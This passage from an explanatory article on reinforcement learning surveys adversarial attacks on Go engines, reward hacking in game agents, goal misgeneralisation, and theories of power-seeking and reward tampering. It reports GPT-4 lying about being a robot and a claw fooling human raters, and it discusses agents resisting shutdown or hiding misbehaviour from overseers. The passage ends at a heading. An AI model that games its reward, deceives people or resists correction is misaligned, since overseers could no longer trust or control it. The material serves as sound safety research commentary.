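| Hand-written positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-written positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% |
| Hand-written positions, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |
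| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% |

The December and May 2024 networks faced different adversaries, so the May network was not necessarily easier to beat. In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then can't recapture, because a rule forbids repeating an earlier position. The defences did increase the computation needed for an attack, especially at long searches. But the adversary in the last row still needed less than 5 percent of the computation used to train its victim.

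The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer. A comment on *Go has been un-solved*, an online discussion of the attack, had suggested that convolutional networks learn to count a group's *liberties*, the empty points next to it, by passing information from stone to stone. This method works in nearly every position but could fail when the stones form a ring. Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer to professional level, and cyclic attacks beat it too, so convolution can't be the whole explanation. They suspect self-play, because an agent that only plays opponents as strong as itself may never explore such positions.

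KataGo's developer gives a similar account in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the same research. Rings come in an enormous number of variants, differing in size, what they enclose and which outside groups they are fighting. They are rare in self-play, and what the network learns about ordinary groups carries over poorly to them. Each adversary stops searching once it has found one or two of the resulting flaws. For the gift attack, he found that changing the repetition rule didn't change the network's outputs, although that rule decides the game in those positions.

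The May 2024 network is the newest one tested this way in published work. KataGo's training has continued since then, and its recent releases support transformers, but given the experiment above, changing the architecture alone probably did not remove the weakness. If no attack on a newer network were known, that could mean either that the network is sound or that nobody has searched hard enough.

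### Points without the race

In *reward hacking*, an agent skillfully maximizes its reward in a way its designers didn't intend. Dharna and colleagues describe the best-known case, in which OpenAI researchers trained an agent to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners, using the game's score as its reward. Players score by hitting targets along the course, and the researchers assumed that an agent with a high score would finish the race. Instead of finishing, the agent circled in a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing. It caught fire and crashed into other boats, but scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

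Suppose, for example, that a course has 30 targets worth one point each, and that finishing it takes two minutes and ends the game. A boat that hits three reappearing targets every ten seconds instead of finishing has 36 points after two minutes and is still scoring. No one could spot this loophole from the scoring rule alone, because it also depends on where the targets are and how soon they return.

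Agents failed in a similar way, on a larger scale, in the dungeon game NetHack. To win, a player must fetch an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and return to the surface. Agents almost never manage this, so researchers commonly reward the game's score instead. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters. In a StarCraft II benchmark for teams of agents, the agents earned reward for damaging enemy units, including their shields. The shields of Protoss units regenerate, so the agents learned to let them recover and then break them again.

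Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that one form of extra reward can't create such loops. The designer gives every state a *potential* $\Phi(s)$, which measures progress, and pays the agent for changes in it:

$$F_t = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t).$$

If the potential is zero when the episode ends, the discounted payments cancel in pairs:

$$\sum_t \gamma^t F_t = -\Phi(s_0).$$

The total extra reward depends only on the starting state, so it can't change which policy is best. If the potential in StarCraft were the current damage to enemy units, the agent would lose the points it had earned by breaking a shield as that shield recovered. This method protects against mistakes in the extra reward, but not against mistakes in the main reward, such as the CoastRunners score.

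An agent can also earn reward without doing the task when people judge its behaviour. In 2017 researchers trained a simulated robot claw to grasp objects by showing people pairs of short clips and asking which looked closer to success. The people saw the scene from one camera, and the agent learned to hold the claw between the camera and the object so that the claw only appeared to be grasping it. Clips that looked like a grasp earned more reward whether or not they showed one, so the agent could learn this without any intention to deceive. The researchers fixed the problem by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

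Agents also exploit the environment itself. OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents could push on themselves even when they weren't touching the ground, so the seekers learned to "surf" on top of boxes over the hiders' walls. The hiders learned to push ramps through the edge of the world, where the seekers couldn't use them. In early tests of the StarCraft benchmark, the agents learned to run out of the area where they had control, and the game's built-in program then fought the battle for them. Their rewards rose steadily, so the researchers thought training was going well.

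A learned model can also have loopholes. An agent trained inside a neural network's simulation of the shooting game *Doom* found ways to move that stopped the simulated monsters from ever firing. The trick relied on errors in the model and would have failed in the real game.

### The right reward and the wrong goal

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents whose reward was correct. In CoinRun, a Procgen game, the player runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin worth a reward of 10. The researchers trained agents with PPO on varied levels in which the coin was always at the right-hand end, then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still jumped the gaps and avoided the enemies, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

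An agent that falls into the first gap has failed to generalise its skills. These agents kept their skills and used them for something else, which Langosco and colleagues call *goal misgeneralisation*. Their formal definition compares two explanations of the path $\tau$ that an agent takes in the new environment. One is that the agent is pursuing some reward function $R$, and the other is that it is a device $d$ with no goal:

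$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d),$$

where $\eta$ is the probability of each reward function or device before anyone has seen the agent act. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the agent earns little of the intended reward and $p_{\text{agt}}$ is on average larger than $p_{\text{dev}}$. Running neatly to the right-hand wall is likely for an agent that wants to be there and unlikely for a random policy. The definition concerns behaviour only. It doesn't require that the network contain anything like a wish.

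Moving the coin in 2 percent of the training levels greatly reduced the failure, and moving it in more levels reduced the failure further. Even agents trained without any moved coins reached the coin somewhat more often than they would have if it had been invisible, so the coin had some effect on their behavior.

In a maze with cheese as the reward, the false cue was harder to remove. Agents trained with the cheese in the top right corner went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. When the researchers placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner, the agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

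In another maze, which had no location cue, the reward in training was a yellow line, and the test offered a red line and a yellow gem. The agent chose the gem 89 percent of the time. The training reward never distinguished colour from shape, so neither choice was wrong by that measure, and the outcome depended on which feature the network learned more easily. In a fourth game, agents earned reward by opening chests with keys, and keys were scarce during training. The agents learned to pursue keys for their own sake, and when the test levels had twice as many keys as chests, they routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests.

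*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies a remedy based on regret, the quantity that PAIRED uses to design levels. Suppose a coin is worth 10 points and is at the end of the level in 99 levels out of 100. An agent that always runs right and misses every moved coin averages 9.9 points, and one that seeks the coin averages 10. Training that maximizes the average score could stop at either, because they differ by only 1 percent. But the worst-case regret of always running right is 10 points, on the level with the moved coin. A designer rewarded for regret would generate more of those levels until the agent could no longer score well by always running right.

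The paper proves that training that nearly maximises average performance can leave goal misgeneralisation in place, while training that nearly minimises worst-case regret cannot. In grid-world experiments, existing regret-based methods were more robust than random variation of levels, though they didn't always find the policy the theory predicts. The remedy also assumes that the designer can generate the situation that separates the two goals. In CoinRun that means moving the coin, but for an agent that will act in the real world, nobody may know which situation to generate.

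### Keeping options open

These agents did little harm, because an agent with the wrong goal in CoinRun just runs to a wall. Langosco and colleagues worry that more capable systems might seek power as a means to a wrong goal or keep their operators from shutting them down. Two theoretical arguments support that worry, but each depends on premises that don't clearly hold for the game agents.

Alexander Turner and colleagues set out the first in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). Suppose an agent can either switch itself off permanently or enter a room with three doors, each leading to a different place where it then stays. Its goal is unspecified, so each of the four final states is given a random reward from the same distribution. With a discount factor close to 1, the best policy heads for the state with the highest reward. That state is behind one of the doors three times in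 four, so for most rewards the best policy avoids switching off.

They define the *power* of a state as the average value it offers an optimal agent over many possible reward functions $R$:

$$\text{Power}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\bigl[V^*_R(s) - R(s)\bigr].$$

If rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the off state has power 0.5 and the room has power 0.75, the average of the largest of three draws. Turner and colleagues also prove a version that doesn't need random rewards. It considers every way of rearranging any given reward function's values among the states. When the environment has the right symmetry, at least as many of these arrangements favour the side with more options as favour the other side.

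The mathematics is sound, but the theorems apply only to optimal policies in finite environments that the agent observes completely. They also give all arrangements of reward equal weight, whereas designers choose rewards for a purpose and could choose one that makes the agent favor being switched off. The argument is best read as a reason to expect that a very competent agent with an arbitrary goal would resist being switched off. It does not show how likely training is to produce such an agent.

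### Taking over the reward

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne give the other argument in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022). They imagine a box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how well the world is going. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. The agent's experience fits equally well with the hypothesis that reward equals the number on the box and the hypothesis that reward equals the number the camera sees. The agent can easily test them by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. The agent then receives a reward of 1, and from that point its best plan is to control what the camera sees and to stop anyone from interfering.

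The conclusion depends on several assumptions. The agent must form hypotheses about the world at least as well as people do, and it must plan rationally under uncertainty, including about when an experiment is worth doing. It must not be strongly biased towards the hypothesis its designers intended. It must also have a wide enough range of actions to make an intervention possible, and be able to outmanoeuvre people who try to prevent it. Cohen and colleagues argue that, under these assumptions, the agent would keep putting resources into protecting its reward, with catastrophic results for people who need the same resources. They suggest that agents that imitate people or plan only over short periods might avoid this outcome.

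*Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), by Cohen and four co-authors including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposes that governments forbid building sufficiently capable agents that plan over long periods, because testing could not show them to be safe. An agent that can recognise a safety test has a reason to behave well until the test is over, and a test that offers it a real chance to take control would itself be dangerous.

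### Does a trained agent seek reward?

Turner himself raised the main objection to the reward argument in a 2022 essay, *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*. In a policy gradient, reward determines how strongly an update reinforces the actions that came before it. The trained policy need not represent reward, let alone pursue it. The CoinRun result supports his argument, because an agent that pursued reward would have turned back for the coin. If Turner is right, an agent that has never tampered with its reward signal may have no tendency to start, because it has never been reinforced for doing so.

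The objection is strongest for policies like those trained with PPO, which turn an observation directly into an action. It is weaker for an agent like MuZero, which predicts rewards and searches for the actions that lead to the most reward. If such an agent modeled the world well enough to include the machine that computes its reward, Cohen and colleagues' premise would describe it fairly well. But each of MuZero's models covers a single game, which doesn't include that machine. The objection also doesn't rule out other wrong goals, and Turner's earlier argument about keeping options open applies to most goals, not just to reward.

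In *"The Era of Experience" Has an Unsolved Technical Alignment Problem* (April 2025), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes responds to David Silver and Richard Sutton's case for agents that learn mainly from their own experience. Silver and Sutton suggest that a network could combine real-world measurements, such as a user's heart rate and hours of sleep, into a reward, and that user feedback could correct the reward over time. Byrnes objects that a capable agent could earn such a reward by falsifying the measurements, or by deceiving or pressuring the user who gives the feedback.

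Much of Byrnes's critique concerns what he calls the usual debugging loop, in which researchers train an agent, see it do something unwanted, change the reward and train again. This worked for the claw, but it depends on the agent misbehaving visibly. Byrnes expects it to fail once an agent understands that visible misbehaviour leads to correction. He also warns against being reassured by today's language models, because he attributes their mostly decent conduct largely to imitation of people. In his view, an agent that learned from reward alone would not acquire decency this way and would, by default, treat people with indifference.

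Byrnes calls the problem unsolved but not insoluble, and thinks a reward modelled on human social instincts might help. His criticism of the proposed reward is convincing, since the claw learned a policy that earned human approval without doing the task. His prediction about hidden misbehaviour is harder to assess from game agents, because they concealed nothing on purpose and people caught their failures by watching them play.

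### Looking inside AlphaZero

Behaviour in tests can mislead, so it would help to read an agent's knowledge from its network. McGrath and colleagues tried this in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022). For each of many concepts that chess players and engines use, such as material balance, king safety and threats, they fitted a simple linear model, or *probe*, to predict the concept from the activity in a given layer. They repeated this for every layer and at many stages of training to find where and when each concept appeared. The probes could predict many human concepts, although AlphaZero was not trained on human games. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the network but doesn't establish that the network uses it to choose a move.

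Probes find only concepts that people already have. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people lack. They searched for directions in the network's activity that separated the lines of play AlphaZero's search preferred from those it rejected. They kept a concept only if it was absent from human games and if examples of it taught a weaker version of the network to choose better moves. Four leading grandmasters then tried positions that illustrated the concepts, studied AlphaZero's answers to some of them, and tried new positions. All four found AlphaZero's moves more often afterwards, but the study had no control group, so some of the gain may come from practice alone.

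The results are encouraging, but they are far from explaining how AlphaZero chooses a given move. They also came from looking for useful knowledge, whereas the ring in Go is a case of missing knowledge, which researchers found by training an attacker rather than by examining the network.

### Reward first or text first

An agent trained on reward from the start has no human examples to keep it near familiar behaviour. This allowed AlphaGo Zero to replace some of the standard corner sequences of Go with its own, but it also allowed the CoastRunners boat to circle a lagoon collecting points instead of finishing the race. A language model starts from human text and often writes out its reasoning before it acts. People can read that reasoning, though it may not reflect what determined the action. With AlphaZero, people can inspect only the move probabilities, values and search tree.

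Starting from human text has drawbacks too. In a 2023 safety test that Dharna and colleagues describe, GPT-4 needed a hired worker to solve a puzzle that keeps programs off websites. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have impaired vision. Researchers had suggested hiring someone and relayed the messages, but the model came up with the lie itself. In its written reasoning, it said it should hide being a robot and make up an excuse. That reasoning exposed the deception, but a model that hadn't learned from human text would have been unlikely to know which excuse a person would believe.

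Game agents have two other advantages. Most act only in a narrow simulated world, and AlphaZero, for instance, can only choose legal moves. Their reward is also often a few lines of readable code, whereas a language model's reward may come from another network trained on human judgements. Even a readable reward can be misunderstood, as CoastRunners shows. Both advantages come from the games more than from the training method, so an agent trained on reward in the open world would lose the first and, for most tasks, the second.

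Developers now usually train a model on human data first and on reward afterwards. Dharna and colleagues (2026) conclude that this combination has not ended reward hacking and can make it worse. Language models trained to be helpful may learn to flatter, because people reward answers that match their beliefs. The Minecraft agent pretrained on web video learned to select a recipe and close the menu quickly, which made the item appear in its inventory without being crafted. The item was useless, but the agent was still rewarded for it. Its developers suspected that this kept it from learning to craft properly. The version with extra training on the early game didn't do this, perhaps because it already crafted reliably and could earn more reward by going on.

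In another case, researchers trained an agent to find a character called the Oracle, several levels down in the game NetHack. They rewarded it when the game signalled that it had reached the Oracle, and also when a language model judged that it seemed to be making progress. The agent triggered the game's signal in 40 percent of attempts, more than any earlier agent, but did so without leaving the first level. It killed and ate a yellow mould, which made it hallucinate. Monsters then appeared as other creatures, and eventually one beside it looked like the Oracle. Earlier agents had never found this trick. The researchers suspect that their agent found it because the language model's guidance made it a better explorer.

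## Is reward enough for general intelligence, and why did research turn to language models?

In 2020, OpenAI's language model GPT-3 showed how much a network could learn from text. A year later, four DeepMind researchers defended the older idea that intelligence comes from pursuing reward. They included David Silver, who had led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the field's standard textbook. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposes that every ability we associate with intelligence serves to maximise the agent's reward in its environment. Its main example is a squirrel.

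1. A squirrel's brain receives sensations and sends commands to the body. An observer can describe its behaviour as maximising one quantity, such as satiation.
2. In a real forest, staying fed takes perception to pick out good nuts, planning to choose where to bury them, memory to find them again, and social intelligence to mislead thieves.
3. Behaviour that keeps the squirrel as well fed as possible must therefore show all of these abilities, although nothing rewards them separately.
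4. The human world makes even more varied demands, so maximising a reward there would take general intelligence.

The choice of reward hardly matters on this view. An agent that earned a point for each round pebble it collected would have to learn about tides, tools and vehicles, and might found a company to collect more. The researchers also conjecture that a powerful agent learning by trial and error in a rich enough environment would acquire these abilities in practice.

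Three claims are easy to confuse here, though any one of them can be false while the others are true. The first is that a reward can express any goal. The second is that getting the most reward in a rich world takes general abilities. The third is that learning from reward will produce those abilities in a feasible amount of time.

### Can a reward express every goal?

Sutton's *reward hypothesis* is that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. Silver and colleagues assume less, because their argument works with any one of many rewards. But someone who wants an agent to do a particular job needs a reward that describes that job.

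*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proved that Markov rewards, which depend on the current state and action but not on what happened earlier, can't capture every task. For example, in a grid where the state is the agent's position, no Markov reward captures the task "always move in the same direction" if the agent may choose which direction.

A smaller case shows why. Suppose an agent alternates between two rooms whatever it does, and presses a red or a blue button in each. The task is to press different colours in the two rooms. A policy's value is one amount for its choice in the first room plus another for its choice in the second, so

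$$V(\text{red, blue}) + V(\text{blue, red}) = V(\text{red, red}) + V(\text{blue, blue}).$$

The two acceptable policies are on the left and the two unacceptable ones are on the right. Since the two sides have equal totals, the acceptable policies can't both be worth more than both unacceptable ones.

Abel and colleagues also found an efficient way to tell whether a suitable reward exists. Their algorithm writes the task as a set of linear inequalities and solves them for the rewards. The inequalities require every acceptable policy to beat the policies that differ from it by one action. They ran the algorithm on randomly chosen tasks in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some tasks had no suitable reward, and such tasks became more common as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also proved that a task can have a suitable reward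 in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. This matters for a general agent because its designer may not know which environments it will act in.

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) treat a goal as a set of preferences between probability distributions over possible histories. They show that a Markov reward can express the goal if and only if those preferences meet five conditions.

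| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Completeness | For any two prospects, one is better or they are equally good |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C |
| Independence | Mixing A and B with the same third prospect, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better |
| Continuity | If B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B |
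| Temporal indifference | Adding the same step before two futures scales the difference between them by a fixed factor from 0 to 1 |

The first four are the standard conditions of expected-utility theory. The last makes it possible to divide the utility $u$ of a history into rewards, one step at a time:

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h).$$

Here $t$ is a step, $h$ is everything after it, and the discount $\gamma$ may differ from step to step. The button task violates this last condition. Blue is the better choice in the second room if the agent pressed red in the first, but the worse choice if it pressed blue, so the earlier step reverses a preference instead of shrinking it. Letting the agent observe its last button press solves the problem, because it can then be rewarded for changing colour.

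Memory also helps agents with some attitudes to risk. Suppose an agent first receives 0 or 1 point with equal probability, then chooses to take 0 or 1 more. It wants to maximize its average total minus $\lambda$ times the variance. If it always takes the extra point, its total is 1 or 2, for a score of $1.5 - 0.25\lambda$. If it takes the point only after receiving 0, its total is always 1, for a score of 1, which is better whenever $\lambda$ is above 2. The agent can follow this second policy only if it remembers the first result.

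Memory doesn't help a reward express a limit on an average. Suppose a taxi company wants the highest profit that keeps average risk within a limit. Plan A earns 5 and exactly meets the limit, while plan B earns 8 and exceeds it by 1, so the company prefers A. Plan C earns nothing and stays 1 below the limit. If the company tosses a coin each day to choose between C and one of the other plans, combining C with A earns 2.5 on average, while combining C with B earns 4 and still meets the limit, so the company now prefers B. Mixing C into both plans has reversed the preference, which violates independence, so no reward can express it.

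Bowling and colleagues' result narrows the dispute to whether reasonable goals can break these conditions. Limits on average risk seem to be one reasonable example, and engineers use them. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) derives similar conditions for tasks with several objectives, for attitudes to risk, and for *modal* tasks, which concern what an agent could do as well as what it does. The claim that a reward can express every goal is therefore false as it stands, but rewards with enough memory cover a very wide range of goals, and these limits are not what has held agents back.

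### Conflicting aims

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, accept that maximising reward may explain intelligence but argue that the reward should be a list of numbers, one for each aim, rather than a single number. Silver and colleagues had suggested that a weighted sum could combine several aims, but this method is known to rule out some compromises whatever the weights. For example, a robot might have three possible policies, which score 10 for speed and 0 for safety, 0 for speed and 10 for safety, or 4 for both. With weights of $w$ on speed and $1-w$ on safety, the first two policies are worth $10w$ and $10(1-w)$, and one of these is always at least 5. The balanced policy is always worth 4, so the robot never chooses it.

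The example is a stronger objection to weighted sums than to single-number rewards. A reward given at the end, equal to the lower of the two scores, would make the balanced policy best. But a single number generally can't represent a strict priority, in which even the smallest gain in safety must outweigh any gain in speed.

A list of rewards also has a practical advantage. An agent that receives the parts separately can learn policies for other weights in advance, whereas one that has seen only the weighted sum can't tell which part of its reward came from safety, so it has to relearn when the weights change. Silver and colleagues regard a single cumulative reward as the general problem and argue that solving it also solves the special cases. Vamplew and colleagues reply that a single reward is the special case, since it is a list of length one.

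They also point out that the squirrel doesn't have just one reward. Evolution selects for reproduction alone, but animals have separate drives for hunger, thirst, pain and company, and even salt intake involves signals from taste, digestion and the blood. *Reward Is Not Enough*, an online essay, gives the example of a young bird that learns to sing by comparing its song with a built-in standard. If better singing brought more reward, that reward would also affect how the bird chose between practising and looking for food. Someone designing the bird's brain would therefore want to train singing and decision-making with different signals. Silver and colleagues' view allows for this, because an agent's internal reward can differ from the goal it serves. Biology thus fits the idea that one overall objective can produce intelligence, but suggests that the learner itself needs more than one signal.

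### Does a rich world demand general abilities?

An agent that gets the most reward must have every ability that doing so requires. This is true almost by definition, and critics have complained that the paper contains little more. In TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), Herbert Roitblat calls the thesis so vague that it is nearly meaningless and objects that its supporters repeat it instead of offering specific evidence. Slides for a course at McGill University describe the paper more kindly, as a thought experiment.

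The thesis has content because it predicts that simple rewards will produce abilities nobody specified. Silver and colleagues cite AlphaZero, whose only reward was the result of each game, yet it learned openings, endgames and king safety. But AlphaZero learned only what its board games required. Developing general intelligence this way would depend mostly on the environment, and nobody has built one that demands everything the human world does.

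The natural world may not require general intelligence either. Beetles live in the same forest as the squirrel and reproduce successfully without planning or bluffing. A beetle that maximised its number of offspring might need to understand chemistry and farming, but evolution and learning both stop well short of the maximum. An agent improves by making small changes to what it already does, so it can settle into a simple habit that earns a fair reward and never find a better habit. A rich world also offers more ways to earn reward without learning the intended skill, as the CoastRunners boat did.

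### Would learning from reward get there?

The conjecture about learning matters most to engineers. Silver and colleagues do not guarantee how much experience an agent would need, and they concede that learning would fail in some artificial environments. They respond to the worry that a reward carries too little information by arguing that an agent can learn from everything it observes. It can predict future rewards, build a model of its environment, and watch other agents.

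Animals also start with many innate abilities. Silver and colleagues mention the newborn gazelle, which may have to run from a lion before it has had time to learn anything. They count evolution as a process that maximises reproductive success, so what an animal inherits is also a product of reward. Their thesis can therefore account for innate abilities, but this makes it less useful to an engineer, who can't repeat hundreds of millions of years of evolution and needs a quicker way to give an artificial agent the same head start.

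Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that a zebra can run soon after birth because evolution has already produced most of that ability. He regards pretraining on internet text as a crude but practical substitute for evolution.

### The computer as a game

In December 2016, OpenAI released *Universe*, software that turned ordinary computer programs into reinforcement-learning environments. An agent saw the pixels of a remote screen and controlled a virtual keyboard and mouse. The first release had about a thousand environments, including browser games and web tasks, and software read many of the scores from the screen. OpenAI hoped that an agent trained on enough environments would learn unfamiliar programs quickly.

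No such agent appeared, and OpenAI later dropped Universe in favour of a library of old console games. Karpathy, who had worked on the project's agents for web pages, told Patel that the project had come far too early. An agent that clicks and types at random almost never completes a task such as booking a flight, so it almost never receives a reward. He thought the network first needed the kind of knowledge that language models now supply.

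Shunyu Yao, then a researcher at OpenAI, gave a similar account in *The Second Half*, an April 2025 essay on his website. He divides reinforcement learning into the algorithm, the environment, and the *priors*, meaning what the agent knows before it starts. Researchers spent decades on algorithms and OpenAI then worked on environments, he writes, but agents still lacked the priors, which came from language pretraining, a method unrelated to reinforcement learning. Around 2019 he had built an agent for text adventure games on top of GPT-2, but it still needed millions of steps to improve at a single game and couldn't transfer what it had learned to another.

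Karpathy's and Yao's accounts are partly hindsight. Both were explaining in 2025 why the method that had won was the right one, and neither could point to an experiment that gave reward-only agents the money and attention that work on text later received. But some of the evidence is older. In a 2021 podcast interview, OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba said the company had closed its robotics team, which had trained the robot hand that solved a Rubik's Cube. He explained that OpenAI made very fast progress wherever it had plenty of data, and that robotics lacked it.

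### What text supplied

A language model learns by predicting the next *token*, a word or part of a word. If the model gave the correct token a probability of one in a thousand, that token carries about 10 bits of information. A clipped Atari reward that arrives once in a hundred steps carries about 0.08 bits per step, so the token carries about as much information as 125 steps of play. Text also contains what an agent would otherwise have to learn by trial and error, such as what a key is for or how people book flights.

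A single text-trained network can also serve many purposes. OpenAI Five and GPT-3, which OpenAI trained about a year apart, show the difference. The GPT-3 figures come from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020).

| | OpenAI Five | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 159 million | 175 billion |
| Training data | About 45,000 years of self-play | 300 billion tokens of text |
| Computation for training the network (petaflop/s-days) | 770 | 3,640 |
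| Tasks | Dota 2 with 17 heroes | Translation, answering questions, simple arithmetic, writing and others |

Training GPT-3 took 4.7 times as much computation as updating OpenAI Five's network, but the difference in total cost was smaller because updates accounted for only about 30 percent of OpenAI Five's cost. Most of the rest went on playing the games. At the same price for computation, OpenAI Five's whole budget would have paid for about 2,600 petaflop/s-days of updates. GPT-3 took perhaps one and a half times that amount, and it could attempt a new task from a description and a few examples, with no further training. GPT-3 did many of these tasks badly, whereas OpenAI Five had beaten the world champions at its one game.

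Language models also attracted paying customers. OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 in June 2020 and released ChatGPT in November 2022, while its Dota 2 agents had no obvious commercial use. Commercial success paid for the next, larger models and drew researchers away from games, though it doesn't show that a method leads to general intelligence.

The turn to text is strong evidence that learning from reward alone was not a practical way to build a general assistant with the methods and computers of the time, but it doesn't settle whether reward is enough for general intelligence. In 2021 Silver and colleagues accepted that language models had been very successful, but argued that recorded data can be used to solve only problems that people have largely solved already. They wrote that a large record of squirrels gathering nuts would be unlikely to show how to build a nut harvester.

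### Reward on top of text

Reinforcement learning then came back as a second stage of training. In *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022), Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI started from GPT-3, which tended to continue a user's text when it should have followed the instruction. They first trained it on answers that people had written, then asked people to rank several of the model's answers to the same request. A *reward model* $r$ learned to predict these judgements:

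$$\Pr(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y_1)-r(y_2))}}.$$

If two answers have rewards of 2 and 1, the reward model predicts that people will prefer the first answer 73 percent of the time. PPO then trained the language model to produce answers with high rewards, with a penalty for differing too much from the starting model. AlphaStar's training used a similar penalty for departing from human play.

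People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-weight model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights. For the largest model, the reinforcement-learning stage used 60 petaflop/s-days of computation, less than 2 percent of what pretraining used. Training on reward efficiently changed how the model used its knowledge, but most of that knowledge came from pretraining.

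A reward based on human judgement has a weakness, because the model can learn to please the judges. In mathematics and programming, a computer can instead check the final answer or run the code. The Chinese company DeepSeek tested this approach in January 2025 with *DeepSeek-R1-Zero*. It started from a pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and skipped the usual stage of imitating written solutions. The model earned reward for a correct final answer and for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format, but not for the content of the reasoning.

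The training algorithm, *group relative policy optimisation*, keeps PPO's clipping but has no critic. For each question the model writes a group of answers, and the advantage of answer $i$ is its reward compared with the group's:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{standard deviation}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

If 4 of 16 answers are correct and receive 1 point each, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Correct answers then have an advantage of 1.73 and wrong answers have an advantage of −0.58, so training makes the reasoning in the four correct answers more likely.

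During training, the model's share of correct answers on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6 to 71.0 percent. Taking the most common of 64 answers to each problem raised it to 86.7 percent. The version of the paper that *Nature* published in September 2025 gives 77.9 percent for single answers. The model's solutions also grew much longer as it learned to check its work and try other approaches. But they mixed languages and were hard to read, so DeepSeek trained its public model, R1, on some written examples before reinforcement learning.

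R1-Zero is the closest a language model has come to AlphaGo Zero's method, but it started from a pretrained model. If every answer in a group is wrong, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing, just as DQN learned nothing on Montezuma's Revenge. If the model answers a question correctly 15.6 percent of the time, 93 percent of groups of 16 answers will contain at least one correct answer. If it answered correctly once in 10,000 attempts, only 0.16 percent of groups would. Pretraining made the reward common enough to learn from. It also took far more compute than the reinforcement learning. DeepSeek reports about 2.8 million GPU-hours for the base model and about 100,000 for R1-Zero's reinforcement learning.

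Karpathy calls even this form of reinforcement learning terrible, though he thinks earlier methods were worse. A model may write several pages and then receive a single number as its reward. If the solution succeeds, training reinforces every step, including mistakes the model later corrected. He compares this to sucking supervision through a straw.

### New abilities, or better use of old ones?

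Researchers disagree about whether this training teaches a model anything new. The usual test gives a model $k$ attempts at each problem and counts the problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. If the chance of success on one attempt is $p$, the chance of solving the problem within $k$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$.

Suppose a test has two problems, and a pretrained model solves each in 5 percent of attempts. After reinforcement learning, it always solves one and never the other. With one attempt per problem, training raises the average score from 5 to 50 percent. If the model gets 100 attempts per problem and needs only one success, the original model averages 99.4 percent and the trained one still scores 50. In this case, training makes the model more reliable but reduces the range of problems it can solve.

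*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), by Yang Yue and colleagues, compared models trained with reinforcement learning with the original models in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them when both had many attempts, often up to 256. The trained models mostly produced solutions that the original models could already find.

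One objection is that a model allowed many attempts can succeed by lucky guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23 percent of the time. Yue and colleagues checked some of the original models' solutions by hand and found valid reasoning for most of the hard problems they examined. Xumeng Wen and colleagues later counted only answers with correct reasoning, as judged by another language model. By that measure, training helped even when models were allowed many attempts.

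Another objection is that the training was too short. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide mix of problems. It learned to solve some types of puzzle that the original model failed at no matter how many attempts it had, and it improved most where the original was weakest. But the original model had already learned from R1's solutions, so this did not test reinforcement learning on text alone.

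A controlled experiment by Charlie Zhang, Graham Neubig and Xiang Yue (December 2025) may explain the conflict. They built artificial reasoning problems so that they knew exactly what each model had seen in pretraining. Reinforcement learning extended what the models could do when the problems were just beyond their reach, but not when the problems were far too hard or already covered in pretraining. This suggests that training on reward can add abilities just beyond those a model already has. Long training on reward achieved much more in Go, but Go has exact rules and allows unlimited practice.

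### The bet on experience

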